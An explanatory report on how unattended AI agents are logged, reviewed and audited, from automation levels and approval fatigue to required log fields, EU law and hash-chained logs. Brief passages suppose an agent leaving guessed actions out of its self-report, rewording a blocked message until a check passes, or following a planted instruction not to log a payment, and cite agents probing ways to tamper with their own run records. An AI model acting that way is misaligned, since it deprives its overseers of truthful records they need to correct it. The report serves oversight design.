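# Activity logs and after-the-fact reporting for autonomous AI agents

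## Why agents act first and report afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It can send an email, edit a file or move money itself, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to act on its answers. Many agents now work for hours with nobody watching, so the people responsible for the work learn what happened from an activity log, which ordinary software writes while the agent works, and a report, which the agent writes at the end.

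Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and, for its own measurements, defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This report uses the term in a similar sense.

### One night's work

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts department has 2,000 supplier invoices to reconcile, which means checking each one against its order and delivery record. At ten in the evening the accounts manager starts an agent and goes home. For each invoice, the agent opens the document, looks up the order and the delivery record, writes the outcome in the ledger, and then either schedules the payment or emails the supplier with a query. By six in the morning it has taken about 12,000 actions, an average of six per invoice, and left a one-page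 report in the manager's inbox.

Each of those actions is a tool call, meaning one action taken through a tool, together with its inputs and result. When the agent looks up an order, the input is the order number and the result is the order. The agent's language model produces text requesting a call. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result so that the model can choose its next step. The model therefore has no direct access to the ledger, and the scaffold can record the calls that pass through it. This time-ordered record is the activity log. The accounting system and the bank may also keep their own logs.

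Few people read a raw log of 12,000 entries. Most people read a trace instead, which is the log of one run as shown to a reader, often with the agent's reasoning and summaries added. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current products include in a trace: the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, references, and screenshots where the agent used a browser. An audit trail is an activity log that meets a stricter standard: it is complete and protected enough for an outsider, such as the manufacturer's external auditor, to rely on.

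The page in the manager's inbox is the self-report, the agent's own written account of what it did. In it, the agent might write that it matched 1,912 invoices and held 88 for query. The self-report can differ from the log of the same night because the scaffold adds a log entry whenever a call takes place, while the model writes the self-report afterwards and chooses what to include.

In after-the-fact review, the manager checks the agent's actions once it has taken them, using the log, the self-report and the results. Under real-time supervision, she would have stayed at her desk and approved each payment before it went out, or watched the calls as they happened, ready to stop the agent. After-the-fact review runs in a cycle. The agent acts while the scaffold records, and the agent reports at the end of the run. In the morning the manager reads the report, opens the log where something looks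 odd, and perhaps compares a few entries with the ledger. She then corrects any problems, by cancelling a payment or writing to a supplier, and changes the agent's instructions before the next night's run.

Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent a mistake that later review could only find. Suppose the agent misreads a discount rule at 11 p.m. and the manager notices at 9 a.m. the next day. The detection delay, the time from a wrong action to the moment a responsible person knows of it, is ten hours, and at a steady pace the agent has processed another 1,750 invoices under the same misreading. An error that passes the reviewer's usual checks may go undetected for months. A company that lets an agent act first and report afterwards therefore accepts a period of uncorrected error in exchange for not having to watch the agent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage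 the agent can do in that period and how much of it the company can reverse.

### Ten levels of automation

Long before language models existed, engineers described machines that act first and inform people later. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines were not yet feasible for this work, so the report proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it. It also set out ten levels of automation for designers to choose from. The list below paraphrases the condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which most later writers cite.

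| Level | What the computer does | When the human learns of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The human decides |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The human decides |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The human decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Before it happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Before it happens |
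| 7 | Acts, then must inform the human | Afterwards, always |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Afterwards, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Afterwards, at the computer's choice |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Possibly never |

Real-time approval is level 5, and the invoice agent is somewhere from level 7 to level 9. Across those three levels the computer does the same work with the same freedom, and only its reporting changes. The original 1978 table made this easier to see. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, it filled three pages, with separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, and treated "tell" as a separate function alongside getting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. The condensed list combines all of these into a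 single scale from low to high. Johnson and colleagues object that the levels do not form a true order, because whether starting an action matters more than telling someone about it depends on what the machine starts and what it has to tell.

At level 7, the human can count on being informed. In a 1970s machine, the designer could guarantee this by wiring a display to the controls. The invoice agent's self-report looks like level 7 because a page arrives every morning, but the model chooses what the page includes. If the agent guessed at forty illegible order numbers and left the guesses out, the manager still received her report, but for those forty invoices the agent was operating at level 9, where the computer informs the human only of what it decides to mention.

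The activity log works like level 8. It may contain a full record of all forty guesses, but only people who open it will see them. At level 8, the human has to know what to ask, and a manager with no reason to doubt invoice 1,317 will not look it up. An unattended agent therefore usually has both a report, which is certain to arrive but whose contents are uncertain, and a log, which may be complete but which somebody has to consult. The operation is unattended rather than hidden as long as the owner knows the agent is running and can learn what it did.

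The scale also has a narrower scope than its fame suggests. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the 1978 table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", and they quote Sheridan's later surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. No single level can therefore describe a night of 12,000 steps. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this by distinguishing four types of function that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The manufacturer could then let its agent read and compare invoices freely but hold every payment above some sum at level 5. Few companies would want an agent at level 5 for all 12,000 steps, and recent evidence shows fairly clearly why.

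### Why approval in advance gives way

Agents' run lengths vary widely. At the start of 2026, Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the vehicle company Nuro had agents working overnight and returning finished code changes by morning. Approving every call in a run that long is impractical. If the accounts manager spent ten seconds on each of the 12,000 calls, she would need more than 33 hours to approve one night's work. If she only watched, she would see a new call every 2.4 seconds for eight hours.

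An agent that has to ask for permission also sits idle until somebody answers. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command, so users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology firm try an agent that operates a web browser, eight said they would like to leave it running, do something else and come back to review, largely because the agent was slow. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, but he goes back to approving each step for work that touches other teams.

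Frequent prompts also make approvals less reliable, because people who face the same question dozens of times a day stop reading it, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would accept most of them too. To test whether people were accepting prompts out of habit, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At six calls an invoice, the accounts manager would reach her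 fiftieth prompt on the ninth of her 2,000 invoices.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own product, auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a classifier, a second model that examines proposed actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had let through. The testers stopped six that it missed, which leaves 110 that got past both.

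Anthropic also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and the gap may partly reflect who uses each mode, since users chose their own. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. He is less convinced by the company's broader safety claims, especially about malicious instructions planted in what an agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation.

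Users' settings are perhaps better evidence of fatigue than any experiment, because users are protecting their own work. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. That August, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

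Users can stop approving each action and still supervise an agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than fifty sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop vetting each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That seems right for a programmer at a keyboard, but interrupting requires somebody to be there, and nobody is there when the invoice agent runs at three in the morning. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and an unattended run then stops making progress.

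People still approve some agent actions, most often on short tasks. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built and estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are rough because Claude classified each call without seeing the whole run. One of the company's explanations for the difference is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

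Users also object far more often when they are given something worth reading. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers many actions, and a person can keep it in mind and disagree with it. The morning report likewise condenses 12,000 calls into a page that the manager will read, though she has to search the trace for anything the page omits. Returning to a trace is hard work. Nine of the twelve participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained of material that was wordy, repetitive or hard to understand, and several missed small errors that spoiled the result. One said that after failing to check a step straight away, "it's hard for me to go back".

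## What an activity log has to record

A reviewer can find in a log only what someone arranged to record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to work out what a log must contain for anyone to settle a complaint about an agent. A company's agent looks up customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. The auditor finds two accurate log entries, one for the query and one for the email. The log does not show that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second attempt. From the two entries alone, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent did routine work or reworded a forbidden message until it passed the check.

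### Five questions

The paper starts from the verdict an auditor has to give: that a certain action, in a certain context, complied with a rule or broke it, that a certain person or component was responsible, and that the evidence is sound. Each part of the verdict answers one question, and the paper proposes two measures for each question.

| Question | Name in the paper | Measures |
|---|---|---|
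| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the log; total size of the missing phases |
| Was it allowed? | Policy checkability | Share of rules the log can settle; time from a violation until the log can reveal it |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
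| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | Strength of protection against changes, on a four-point scale; time needed to verify it |

A log can have high coverage but low fidelity. Suppose a reviewer needs five fields to reconstruct a payment: the tool, the payee, the amount, the time and the bank's reply. If the scaffold logs all 1,912 of an agent's payments but keeps only the tool and the time, the log's coverage is 1, because no payment is missing, but its fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4. The manager couldn't tell from the log whom the agent paid.

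A phase is a stretch of consecutive steps of one kind, such as drafting, retrying or waiting for approval. Context is difficult to record because, according to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as phases. A log that covers nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also count the missing steps. They leave open how to tell whether a missing approval entry means that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. A scaffold can reduce this ambiguity by marking the start and end of each phase and by writing "not required" instead of leaving a blank.

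The time measure for rules is also narrower than the detection delay, because it stops once someone could find the violation in the log, even if nobody has looked.

The paper defines a run as auditable when it reaches a chosen minimum on seven of the ten measures. It gives no guidance on where to set the minimums and reports no complete audit of a deployed system. For now, the five questions are more useful for designing a log than for comparing products by score.

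### When one field is missing

A reviewer decides whether an action was allowed by comparing it with a rule. Nian and colleagues consider only structural rules, which software can check from the fields of a log. For the accounts department, one such rule might be that any payment above £5,000 needs the manager's approval first. Checking this rule against the log may show that the agent complied, that the agent broke the rule, or that the log lacks the information to decide. In the last case, Nian and colleagues call the rule undecidable and write the outcome as ⊥.

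Their main proposition is that a log can decide a rule only if it preserves every field the rule requires across all the steps that bear on the rule, including any approval steps. If F is the set of required fields and R is the set of fields preserved across those steps, the condition is F ⊆ R. If even one field in F is missing from R, the outcome is ⊥. For the £5,000 rule, F contains the amount, the time of the payment, and the approval with its own time. If the scaffold never records approvals, the rule stays undecidable however many entries the log has. So does every other rule that depends on approval, such as one requiring a second signature for new suppliers or one forbidding people to approve payments they requested.

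The paper concedes that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. Taken literally, the result is also too strict. A £400 payment complies with the £5,000 rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the manager can still clear most of the night's payments from a log without approvals, but not the large ones, which are the reason for the rule. A program that only searched the log for violations would find none among the large payments, and the manager could mistake that for a clean result unless the program listed undecided cases separately.

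Many complaints also involve rules for which log fields alone can't show whether the agent complied. The paper's example is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, which is close to the complaint about the email. A good log would show that a check blocked the first draft and who approved the second. Somebody would still have to read and judge both drafts, so the log would need to preserve the text of the blocked draft even though it was never sent.

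### One entry from the invoice agent's log

Suppose the invoice agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to handle the payments part of its task. Shortly after 3 a.m., the sub-agent schedules the payment for invoice 1,317. A full entry might look like this.

| Field | Recorded value | What a reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 7,902 | Finding the entry and noticing gaps in the sequence |
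| Run | Supplier invoices, night run 212 | Separating this night's work from other runs |
| Time | Requested 03:16:04.210, answered 03:16:04.655 | Putting events in order and matching them with the bank's log |
| Delegation chain | Accounts manager → invoice agent, instance 1 → payment sub-agent, instance 3 | Tracing the payment back to the person who started the work |
| Versions | Name of the model, instructions v12, scaffold v4.1 | Finding other payments that the same version may have got wrong |
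| Phase | Payment, first attempt | Telling a first attempt from a retry after a refusal |
| Action | Bank tool, schedule payment | Knowing what kind of action to check |
| Inputs | £3,480.00 to supplier 0482, account ending 6071, due 14 October | Reconstructing exactly what the sub-agent requested |
| Earlier entries used | 7,898 (order), 7,899 (delivery record) | Checking the information behind the payment |
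| Rule check | Payment rule 4, version 3: allowed | Knowing which rule applied that night |
| Approval | Not required, below £5,000 | Confirming that nobody skipped an approval |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Finding the payment in the bank's own records |
| Reasoning | "Amount matches the order after the 2% early-payment discount" | Learning how the model explained the payment |
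| Integrity code | Computed from this entry and the one before | Detecting later changes to the log |

Some of these fields become useful only after something has gone wrong. If the manager discovers that the agent misread the discount rule, the version field lets her find every payment made under the same instructions. The list of earlier entries lets her go straight to the order the sub-agent relied on. Nian and colleagues point out that traces usually show what each step did but not what it depended on. A reader then has to infer the connection.

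The delegation chain identifies individual copies of an agent because the name of the agent's type may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work across organisational boundaries, recommends lasting identifiers that distinguish each instance from otherwise identical ones. If the invoice agent had started five payment sub-agents and one of them had an outdated supplier list, a log entry reading "payment sub-agent" would not show which payments to recheck. A log that named only the sub-agent would contain one of the chain's three links, and the payment would count as incomplete on the paper's measure. Real chains can be longer, since an agent may load a skill (a package of instructions and code from a third party) that calls a tool, which then calls an outside service.

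Even a complete chain shows only who passed work to whom, not whether the fault lay with the manager's instructions, the agent's reading of them or the sub-agent's payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore advises companies to assign accountability in advance to roles such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions, so that they do not have to find a single decisive actor afterwards.

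The reasoning field can reveal an error that no other field shows. When the agent guessed the illegible order numbers on the forty invoices, each guess looked in the log like an ordinary lookup, with a valid input and a valid result. If the scaffold also saved the model's working text, the manager might find "number illegible, trying this supplier's latest order" and know which payments to check. The scaffold can confirm that the model wrote this text, but not that it describes what actually led to the payment, so the manager should treat it as a lead and check it against the other fields.

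### Who writes the entry

The scaffold or the system that receives the call should write the log, rather than the model. If the model had to call a logging tool, it could leave actions out of the log just as it can leave them out of the self-report. A dishonest supplier could also hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent not to log the payment.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a way to build logging into the scaffold. Code wrapped around each tool writes one entry before the call and another after it, or an error entry if the call fails. The first entry is useful if a system crashes halfway through a payment, because the log then shows an attempt without a result and the manager knows to ask the bank.

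Yu also examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. The framework has a central component for reporting events, but 68 of its 200 source files bypass it and write their own messages. This is only one framework, and Yu counted files by searching for characteristic pieces of code, but the problem is probably common wherever programmers have to remember to log each tool they add. That is a good reason to put the logging code at the one point that all calls pass through.

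A scaffold cannot record what happens outside it. If the agent runs a script that makes fifty payments, the scaffold may log one command, while the bank logs fifty payments. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a use for both kinds of log. The organisation running the agent can record everything the agent receives and produces, which helps explain its behaviour. A tool's provider sees only the requests that reach it, but knows more about their effects. The bank's reference number in the invoice agent's entry links the two logs. If a payment in the bank's log had no counterpart in the scaffold's, the manager would know that something had reached the account by another route.

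The scaffold also has to keep outside text apart from its own statements. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a study of the risks of a widely copied open-source assistant, warns that content from an attacker can distort a log and make it less useful for audits. If an invoice contains the line "approved by accounts manager", a hurried reader of a free-text log could take it for a real approval. Separate fields keep the line among the invoice's contents and leave the approval field unaffected.

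### What current products and formats record

Little public evidence exists about the logs of current products, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them. GitLab, which hosts software projects, has a beta dashboard that covers its own agents and those of other companies. For a session with one of GitLab's agents, the dashboard shows the developer's prompt, the model, the tools the agent called and the project the agent changed. Auditors can download a copy that GitLab describes as immutable. Outside agents run on developers' own machines, so GitLab depends on software there to send it the record. For two of them, Cursor and Codex, a background job does this every 30 minutes. GitLab's announcement doesn't mention blocked attempts or retries, the events that were missing in the email case.

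Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a more detailed design for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In this design, a control layer identifies the agent behind every tool call and adds each call to a log that accepts new entries but no edits.

Nian and colleagues claim that auditors cannot answer basic questions about most deployed systems with confidence. They support this partly with a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. The scan is weak evidence about logs because most of the findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model, and they examined no commercial products. When they ran a later version of the same scanner on OpenClaw, automatic triage classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives. Their comparison of published research is more relevant to the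 claim. None of the earlier approaches they reviewed covers all five questions, and only two offer any protection against undetected changes to the record.

A company that buys agents from several vendors also needs their logs to use the same fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to collect data from running software, has conventions for describing model calls and tool calls. In the 2025 versions, the text of prompts and the inputs and results of tool calls were recorded only if developers switched them on. A system could therefore follow the conventions and log every call without recording enough for a reviewer to reconstruct any of them.

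*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for auditing agents. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, wrote it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit such drafts, and this one has no official standing. According to its own text, it should be cited only as "work in progress" and expires on 29 September 2026.

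The proposal is still a useful example of what a standard might contain. Each entry has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. The outcome can be success, failure, timeout, denial or escalation to a person or a more senior agent, so a blocked email would get its own entry. When an agent hands over work, it must record which agent received it. If the work splits into parallel branches, each branch gets a separate session, which the parent's log must reference.

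Sharif illustrates the format with a £500 transfer that takes 1.2 seconds and produces six entries: the start of the session, a request to screen the transfer against sanctions lists, the answer, a decision to approve, the payment and the end of the session. The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores hashes instead, which are short codes calculated from the data. An auditor who has the original data can recalculate a hash and confirm that it matches, but an auditor without the data cannot read it from the hash. None of the six entries shows who received the £500, so an auditor with only the log could not tell whether the agent had paid an approved supplier. The draft allows companies to keep the raw data in a separate system with restricted access, and they would have to do so to check compliance with a rule about payees.

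### What EU law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law says otherwise.

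The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. The duties would apply to an agent that ranked the manufacturer's job applicants, but probably not to the one that reconciles its invoices, because that use is not on the list.

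Article 12 mostly leaves the choice of fields to the provider. It requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and supervise its operation. It sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, and that list includes the period of each use and the people who verified the result. Sharif's draft presents the list as applying to every high-risk system and gives the old start date, so it is a poor guide to the Act. A log that complies with Article 12 may also fail to answer a company's own questions. For example, a provider could record everything needed to monitor a system's risks but omit the approval field that a customer's payment rule depends on.

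### The cost of a full log

Recording every call takes little time. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a system that intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules and logs the decision. Nian and colleagues report that in tests it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 1% of calls took more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. At 8.3 milliseconds per call, the system would add about 100 seconds over the whole night to the invoice agent's 12,000 calls. Yuan and Zhao also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, which acknowledges that all its evidence comes from its authors' own tools and that independent replication would strengthen it.

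The 8.3 milliseconds cover the entire interception, including a network request and the rule check, so writing the entry probably takes only a small part of that time. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for writing one protected entry in a system that runs inside the operating system's core. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds with a digital signature. These developers also measured their own designs, on different machines, but even the slowest figure is negligible compared with the model's response time. Blocking is likely to disrupt the work more than logging does, because a system that only records never interrupts the agent. AEGIS wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate it would flag 144 of the invoice agent's calls each night.

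The log also needs little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. If the scaffold writes separate entries for the request and the response, 12,000 calls produce at most 48 megabytes a night, plus whatever the company keeps of the invoices and emails.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A full log of one night would contain suppliers' bank details, the names of their staff and everything the manager typed into her instructions. Chan and colleagues observe that business customers increasingly ask not to be logged, and that some providers of language models offer not to log inputs or outputs at all. Google's version of this offer still kept logs for 72 hours for practical reasons. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits the collection of personal data to what a stated purpose requires. Logs can also leak, and Li and colleagues list access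 tokens exposed through logs among the familiar failures of deployed agents.

An agent's activity log also records some of what the people directing it do. GitLab's dashboard links each agent to a developer, which helps an auditor find out who started a session, but an employer could also use it to rank staff by how much they use AI. A summary of Chan and colleagues' paper *Visibility into AI Agents* by the research institute GovAI lists privacy and abuse of power as significant concerns.

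Nian and colleagues answer that companies should design their logs better, by recording selectively, redacting, encrypting and restricting access. They admit that they have not established which of these methods leave a log good enough for an audit. One way to decide, based on their proposition about missing fields, is for the company to list the rules it will need to check, work out which fields each rule requires and redact the rest. Checking a payment rule requires the payee's account but not the name of the supplier's clerk. If a reviewer only needs to know whether two values are the same, as when looking for duplicate payments, the scaffold can replace each account number with the same code every time it appears. Hashes protect less than they appear to, because anyone can hash every plausible amount and see which hash matches. Sharif therefore tells companies to check their logs for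 hashed personal data too.

This method works only for questions that the company foresees. Chan and colleagues want logs partly so that investigators can discover behaviour nobody had thought to look for, and redaction may remove the evidence. They suggest matching the level of detail to the risk, from summaries or samples up to a complete record. This is sensible as long as the company does not judge risk by the size of each action. The invoice agent made its mistake while reading a discount clause, a step that looks harmless. If the company logged only payments in detail, the log would show hundreds of slightly wrong amounts but not what caused them.

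Deleting logs after a fixed period limits the privacy risk while keeping every field until then, but the right period is hard to choose. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's effects may appear long after it has stopped, and that a user may start another agent with the same inputs and memory, so that investigators have to combine the two logs. The six-month minimum in the AI Act could be too short for this. If the manufacturer's external auditor comes once a year, logs kept for only six months won't cover the first half of the audited year. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems to leave time for audits and investigations. A company could also delete in stages, removing the text of emails and the model's reasoning after a few months and keeping amounts, times and approvals until the audit is over.

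Sometimes a company has to delete one person's data before the retention period ends. In that case, Sharif's format destroys the entry and leaves a marker that records only its time, its place in the sequence and the type of action. A reviewer could then see that the agent called a tool at 03:16 and that somebody later removed the details, but could no longer check the call against any rule that depends on those details.

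## How a log is protected against alteration and gaps

Sharif's deletion marker works because the company deleting the entry wants the deletion to be visible. Someone who wanted to hide a payment would change or remove its entry and leave no marker. This would be easy with many current agents. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three came closest, with logs that accept new entries but no edits.

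A log should be kept where the agent cannot reach it. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a group of OpenAI's agents, it found that agents had looked into tampering with the records of their own runs.

### Four properties of a reliable log

The invoice agent's log contains an entry for a payment of £3,480.00 to supplier 0482 at 03:16. The log is unaltered if every entry still reads as it did when the scaffold wrote it. It is complete if every action the agent took that night has an entry. It is true if the entries match what happened, which for this entry means that the bank received a request for £3,480.00. It is attributable if a reader can establish who or what wrote each entry.

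A log can be unaltered without being complete or true. If a bug makes the scaffold record "accepted" whenever the bank refuses a payment, the log may be unaltered and complete but untrue. If a script makes fifty payments that the scaffold does not detect, every entry may be true but the log is incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an international standard for financial auditors that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Cryptography helps mainly with alteration and attribution. To test whether a log is complete and true, an auditor needs a second record from another source.

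### Chaining entries with hashes

The hashes in Sharif's format come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 code.

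A hash stored beside an entry gives little protection by itself, because anyone who changes the entry can recalculate the hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, the hash of the entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

and the first entry uses a row of zeros as its previous hash. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

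| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule £3,480.00 to supplier 0482 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Schedule £912.50 to supplier 0117 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Email a query to supplier 0260 | a94b | 2fd0 |

Suppose somebody changes £912.50 to £412.50 in entry 2. A program that checks the chain recalculates that entry's hash and gets 51c8 instead of a94b. If the culprit replaces a94b with 51c8, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still lists a94b as the previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash from 2fd0 to e6b3. To make the chain consistent again, the culprit has to recalculate every later hash. This changes the hash at the end of the chain, so anyone who wrote down 2fd0 the night before can detect the alteration.

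Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then refers to a hash that no remaining entry has. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a server that decides which tools an agent may use, also numbers the entries, so its checking program can report whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or a changed entry.

Like Sharif's format, *aiAuthZ* puts only hashes of sensitive details in the chain. The company can therefore erase personal data, and the chain still passes the check.

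### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

Suppose supplier 0482 disputes its payment and wants proof that the entry was in the log that night. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof than a chain, which would require the company to supply the data for every later entry so that the supplier could recalculate the final hash.

To build the tree, a program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. With four entries, the steps are:

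- h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ are the hashes of the four entries.
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
- The root is H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the supplier the entry, h₁ and h₃₄. The supplier hashes the entry to get h₂, combines h₂ with h₁ to get h₁₂, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄. It then compares the result with the root, which it must already have from a source it trusts. The proof contains two hashes and none of the text of the other three entries.

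The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the level below. A log of 12,000 entries needs about 14 hashes per proof, or 448 bytes with SHA-256, because 13 levels can hold only 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and 14 can hold 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted Merkle trees to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that one event was present, while they estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their method also lets an auditor who saved yesterday's root check that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. The logger supplies a small set of hashes from which the auditor can recalculate both roots. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify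 websites, uses Merkle trees in the same way.

The accounts manager would gain little from a Merkle tree for her own checks, since a computer can recalculate a chain of 12,000 hashes almost instantly. Merkle trees are more useful for very large logs and for showing one entry to an outsider. Neither structure protects a log that nobody checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that a dishonest logger can safely tamper with the entries under a particular root if they know that nobody will audit it.

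### What a signature adds

A digital signature provides evidence of who wrote a log, which a hash chain alone can't do because anyone can calculate a hash. The writer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signing the latest hash in a chain covers all the earlier entries, because the latest hash depends on them. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on their scale of protection, above unprotected logs, append-only logs and hash chains, because a third party can check a signature without relying on the system that produced the log.

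A valid signature shows only that somebody or something used the key. If the invoice agent can use the scaffold's key, it can sign a false entry. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the work of several agents, therefore keeps the keys in protected hardware that only the recording components use.

Approvals are especially vulnerable, because an agent's own software often records them. Zhao describes a hypothetical company that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an email with an attachment after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the log of the separate server that issues permissions contains no permission for that email. The company's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, so Zhao counts the email as a violation, provided the server's log is complete.

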